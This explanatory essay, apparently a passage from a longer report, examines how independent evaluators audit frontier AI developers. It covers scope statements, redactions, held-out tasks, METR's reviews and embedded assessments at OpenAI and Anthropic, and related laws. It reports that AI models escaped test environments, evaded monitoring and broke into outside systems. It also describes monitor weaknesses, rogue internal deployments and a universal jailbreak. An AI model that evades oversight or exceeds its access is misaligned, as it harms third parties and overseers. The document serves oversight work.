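The measured time horizon didn't depend on any of these answers, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI can keep the measurement and discard the conclusions about risk. METR made this easy by writing, "We have not independently verified these statements". The last row is much less useful, because a reader learns only that the information exists.

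METR also stated what it hadn't covered. In November it left out the risk that a model might sabotage the company that built it, which it had assessed for GPT-5. It explained that the limits of this risk had become harder to define, and that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. Without that explanation, someone comparing the two reports might have thought the risk had gone away.

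Both reports include a note on independence. In the November note, METR disclosed much the same terms as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, including OpenAI's right to review and approve the post. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions to the GPT-5 report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

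Of the redacted material, the exact wording of the checklist probably matters most. A developer that knows a method for improving performance by 40% could honestly deny knowing one that improves it "drastically". Readers can judge what the answer rules out if they can see the question.

Even this careful report was unclear about the most basic field, which is the model tested. GPT-5 is a family of models, and OpenAI's system card lists gpt-5-thinking alongside smaller "mini" and "nano" versions. Sato confirmed in another comment that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, agreed that the report should have said so, and noted that the system card was clearer.

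OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives outside testing much less space. In its contents list, the UK institute's test of the cyber safeguards, the external red-teaming campaigns and two other subjects all begin on the same page. An account that short is enough to report a bad result, because the institute's universal jailbreak proves that the safeguards could fail, regardless of who paid for the test or how long it took.

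OpenAI's claim to have fixed the problem needs more support. A scope statement would include the configuration before and after the repair, and the fact that the institute hadn't been able to verify the final one. OpenAI says near the beginning of the card that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that the results come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. These details help define the scope, but someone who turns straight to the page on outside testing won't see them.

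### Will anyone read it?

One objection to scope statements is that hardly anyone reads them. Northgate's is six paragraphs long, and a journalist on a deadline will quote one sentence. A developer could also use a long statement to hide an embarrassing exclusion, by putting it in the fifth paragraph and "no evidence of serious risk" in the headline.

This is a good argument for writing the short version carefully, but a poor one for leaving out the long version. Insurers, regulators and companies that build on the model have reason to read the details. If one of them finds a problem, other people benefit too. For example, it became clear which GPT-5 model METR had tested after a reader asked about its report.

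The auditor should also write the headline and include the most important exclusion in it. For Heron 2 it could be, "In five days of tests, Heron 2 without its safeguards solved one of ten hard break-in tasks; we did not test the safeguards." Northgate could spend an afternoon showing this line to twenty people outside the field and asking them whether the filters work. If more than a few think that Northgate tested the filters, it should rewrite the line.

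### Does detail help developers train to the test?

A more technical objection is that developers could use the details to train a model to pass, a problem ISED describes as well established. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, and their scores then stop predicting how they handle anything new. A developer can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones to train on.

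A scope statement can describe a test without including its questions. For example, "ten simulated break-ins that take a professional more than eight hours" conveys the test's difficulty without revealing how to pass it. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private, withholds the answers to others, and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't identify individual tasks and train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a privately run safety benchmark, AILuminate, that has reserve sets of prompts to rotate in. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

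Held-out tasks can also reveal whether a developer has trained to the test. Suppose a model solves 80% of 100 tasks that the developer has seen and 60% of 50 equally hard tasks that it hasn't. By chance alone, the two scores would differ by more than about 16 points only once in twenty comparisons:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.16

The gap of 20 points is therefore good evidence that the model has an unfair advantage on the tasks the developer has seen. If the evaluator had withheld only ten tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 31 points, so a 20-point gap would be weak evidence. According to ISED, evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of their questions, but the right amount is still under debate.

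Some scope details carry a risk even without the questions. If Northgate writes that nobody tested the filters in Swahili, a criminal knows which language to try. Northgate could publish "we tested the filters in four languages" and name them only to Calder until somebody has tested the others. Hiding the exclusions from the public protects against attackers, but it doesn't stop a developer from neglecting the untested areas, because the developer usually knows the exclusions already.

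### One line with two annexes

These objections suggest a report in three parts: a one-line conclusion, a public annex with all the fields, and a confidential annex for details that could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

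| Part | Who reads it | What Northgate would put in it |
|---|---|---|
| One-line conclusion | Everyone | The result, the time spent, and the most important exclusion |
| Public annex | Customers, insurers, researchers, journalists | The six-paragraph statement and a list of redactions |
| Confidential annex for the developer | Calder's board, executives and safety staff | How the model broke in, and weaknesses that Calder should fix |
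| Confidential annex for a trusted body | A regulator or government institute | The same, with the test tasks and complete records of the runs |

The confidential annex needs two versions, one for the developer and one for the regulator. Calder, the developer, needs to know about its model's weaknesses but shouldn't see the test tasks, because it could train on them. The regulator needs to see the tasks to judge whether the test was any good.

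A confidential annex can also be used to hide bad findings, so the auditor needs rules about what can go there. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would give evaluators full editorial control. It would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex on the day of the report, so that a regulator who read the annex a year later could confirm that nobody had changed it.

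The public conclusion must also seem fair to someone who has read the confidential annex. Suppose the one task Heron 2 solved depended on a flaw in software that thousands of real companies use. Northgate would be right to keep the flaw secret until the software's maker had fixed it. But "one of ten" would sound more reassuring than it should, so Northgate would also have to say publicly that the successful attack could work outside the simulation.

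## What do reviews outside the release window add?

Northgate tested Heron 2 for five days before its release. By then Calder's engineers could have been using the model for months to write code and run experiments, with permissions that no customer would get. Testing a model just before launch makes most sense if the danger starts at launch, but METR argued in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that it can start earlier.

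### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment during internal testing, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI.

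The models did this damage while the companies were still testing them, so an audit in the week before launch could have come too late. It would probably also have examined the wrong thing, because the failures were partly in the companies' test environments and monitoring.

Launch is still a sensible deadline for some tests, because that is when the number of people who could misuse a model jumps and the filters that screen customers' requests have to start working. But to assess what a model might do inside the company, reviewers need to examine the company over a period, including its unreleased models and the systems that monitor them.

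### Four reviews on four sets of terms

METR carried out several reviews of this kind in 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot review inside OpenAI, which The Straits Times covered in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on its longest review, which Infobae described in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

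| Review | Dates | Access | Question | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Anthropic's February risk report | Published 8 May | The report and extra non-public material | Does the evidence support Anthropic's conclusion? | Its review of the original text, and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections |
| Four companies | Assessment window of 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and information on how the company used and monitored AI | Could AI agents inside these companies start operating without human knowledge or permission? | An industry-wide report that no company had to approve, without any company information that its owner held back |
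| Pilot at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Could internal agents get past OpenAI's monitoring? | A broad summary, without saying independently what OpenAI had redacted |
| Assessment at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Its overall conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |

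All but the pilot gave METR more freedom than its release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had to approve the text.

### What the reviewers could find out

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

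It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's launch in February. METR had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The absence of such reports for three months is weak evidence, since a company might keep such a success secret, but testers working before the launch could not have had it.

Auditors who review a developer's report don't choose its subject, but they can point out what it overlooks. METR said that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. By November, METR thought that something like this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that performance on well-defined tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae,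 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them.

A release test of one finished model can't measure how fast a company is improving its models. Public test scores give some idea, but they leave out models that the company hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 from test scores and attributed the difference to the newer models. That difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the extra models alone didn't change the estimate much. Access to internal records was more useful for explaining the acceleration. It allowed METR to say with confidence that faster growth in computing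 power wasn't the cause, while outsiders would have had to guess.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's internal information. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

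The four-company report examined what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A release test can measure means, or what a model is able to do, and may give some evidence of motive. Opportunity depends on the permissions a company gives its agents and on who is watching them, so METR had to ask the companies. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

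### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the pilot at OpenAI. Both researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

A tester with access only to the model might have learned that it sometimes tries to avoid oversight, but not whether OpenAI would notice. The pilot could determine this for OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when the work began. OpenAI was already expanding that system during the three-week pilot. The summary METR and Redwood published on 22 October described monitoring that was three months out of date.

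OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes. Readers can therefore conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps in July, and that OpenAI says it has closed them. Another review would be needed to determine whether the expanded system has new gaps.

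OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary. There is a good reason to withhold details, because an account of how to evade monitoring could help other people's agents do it, or a future model that learned from the account. But METR and Redwood had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, so readers don't know whether OpenAI removed one line or half of the findings. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later evaluations.

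### What readers still have to take on trust

METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of submitting about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to a German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The public therefore knows what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. METR itself said that people had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

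This matters more because the evidence did not point clearly in one direction. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have read the same records and settled on 1.4 instead of 2.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The risk of helping other developers go faster is a strong reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or a second group of evaluators,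 who could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything.

A finding also isn't reliable just because it sounds bad for the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and some investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed. McCandlish said the project had begun earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress.

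The four-company report had a different weakness. Each company could leave at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. The public therefore knows that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others left. Suppose ten companies join such a review and the reviewers find a serious fault at three of them. If two of those three leave, the published report will show a serious fault at one company in eight, when the true rate was three in ten.

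METR openly said that its relationships with the companies had affected the work. It had offered the silent exit partly for the sake of those relationships, and it had set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer would learn little about which one monitored its agents best. METR stood by its conclusions, and none of these choices seems outrageous by itself, but together they show how a company can influence a report about it without asking for changes.

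The host's help can have a similar effect. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up research. They collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have done the job in eleven weeks without them, but their views probably influenced how it interpreted the evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

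### How to design an embedded assessment

The pilot at OpenAI was an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR ran the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a fault that made some agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

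The paper argues for working on site mainly because remote testers would struggle to confirm that a copy of the developer's systems built for them matched the real ones, which change all the time. People on site can also ask the engineer who built something how it works, and notice when the answer doesn't fit what they see.

Security is another reason. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works only on the developer's computers has less for such attackers to steal.

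GovAI's authors set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Range of options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, the models' alignment | At least these three, and eventually more |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | Access equal to that of staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
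| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, as long as the work needs, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
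| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body if other routes fail |

The recommendation to stay continuously is the most demanding. A simple calculation shows its appeal. Suppose a fault in a company's monitoring lasts two weeks and starts at a random time, and reviewers can find it only while it exists. If they come for three weeks in every quarter of 13 weeks, the chance that their visit overlaps with the fault is

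(2 + 3) / 13 ≈ 38%

Reviewers who visit for three weeks once a year have a 5/52 chance, or about 10%, of being present at some point during a two-week fault that starts at a random time. Permanent reviewers will be present for any such fault, although they may fail to notice it. Good records reduce this advantage, because visitors can find an old fault in the logs. But a fault in monitoring may leave gaps in the logs.

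An assessment after an incident is easier to justify to a busy company, but harder to do well at short notice. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack separately from the pilot. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's statement that two of its staff and one person from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. GovAI notes that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If evaluators had already been working at OpenAI, they could have skipped some of the legal and practical arrangements and started sooner.

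### Why developers hesitate

Developers worry that outside evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. The paper points out that banks and nuclear plants already manage this risk. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. If a similar rule restricted outside evaluators from joining competitors, they might be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

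The legal risk is harder to remove. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and the same could happen to an evaluator's notes. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. This seems a better argument for making the assessments compulsory than for abandoning them.

Also, few people can do this work. An evaluator who spends three months at one company isn't available during that time to test another company's new model before its launch. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help it hire, but new evaluators need time to gain experience.

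### The minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. In the letter, the forum asks for five conditions.

Evaluators must be independent, which means that no AI company may own or govern them, they may have no other significant business with the companies, and they may not accept any reward that depends on their findings. Each company should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers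 and other third parties.

By these conditions, the pilot at OpenAI was not open enough, because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The eleven-week assessment did better on this, but the letter would put a time limit on redactions. Anthropic has said it is still weighing the pros and cons of its own.

The condition about rewards does not clearly cover support such as METR's free use of the companies' models. An evaluator can worry about losing that support even if nobody makes it depend on a particular finding.

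The signatories want companies to publish more and to give independent researchers wider access, as well as embedding. An outside researcher has no host to please and can publish a result that an embedded team has promised to keep private.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

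Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators access like that of employees, but critics say they haven't received it. According to thezvi, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to study.

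Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and having asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access in public. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says nobody has yet standardised the rules for such work.

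The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the promise, but the agreements still improve on the pilot in at least one way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. These disclosures help readers see the limits of the evidence. They do less to protect an employee with bad news, who may doubt that OpenAI will confirm it.

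### What law and pledges require

The rules that mention outside assessment apply to different things, and a company could satisfy one without doing anything about the others.

| Rule | What it governs | Who does the examining | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | A model | Independent external evaluators | A voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act |
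| Illinois SB 315 | A company, every year | A third-party auditor | Law |
| California SB 53 | A company's internal use of its models, usually every three months | The company itself | Law |
| White House accord | A company | An external auditor or evaluator | A voluntary pledge |

The European code comes closest to requiring a release audit. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions, such as for models no riskier than one they have already assessed.

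California's SB 53 is the only rule in the table aimed specifically at the period before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They can replace the default schedule with another reasonable one if they tell the office in writing. The law doesn't require an outsider to check the summary, but a developer could use an embedded evaluator's work to support it.

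Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern who would check AI systems. The first version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. The early text of AB 1405 would have required anyone who audits AI under a state law to enrol with a state agency, and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Lawmakers often rewrite bills heavily, so anyone relying on either one should check its current text and whether it became law.

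OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Since those agreements cover training and internal use, OpenAI apparently reads the accord as applying to the company rather than to any particular launch.

Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside review of a company. A large developer must undergo a yearly audit and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer that rarely used third parties might still pass the audit on that point if its framework described this accurately.
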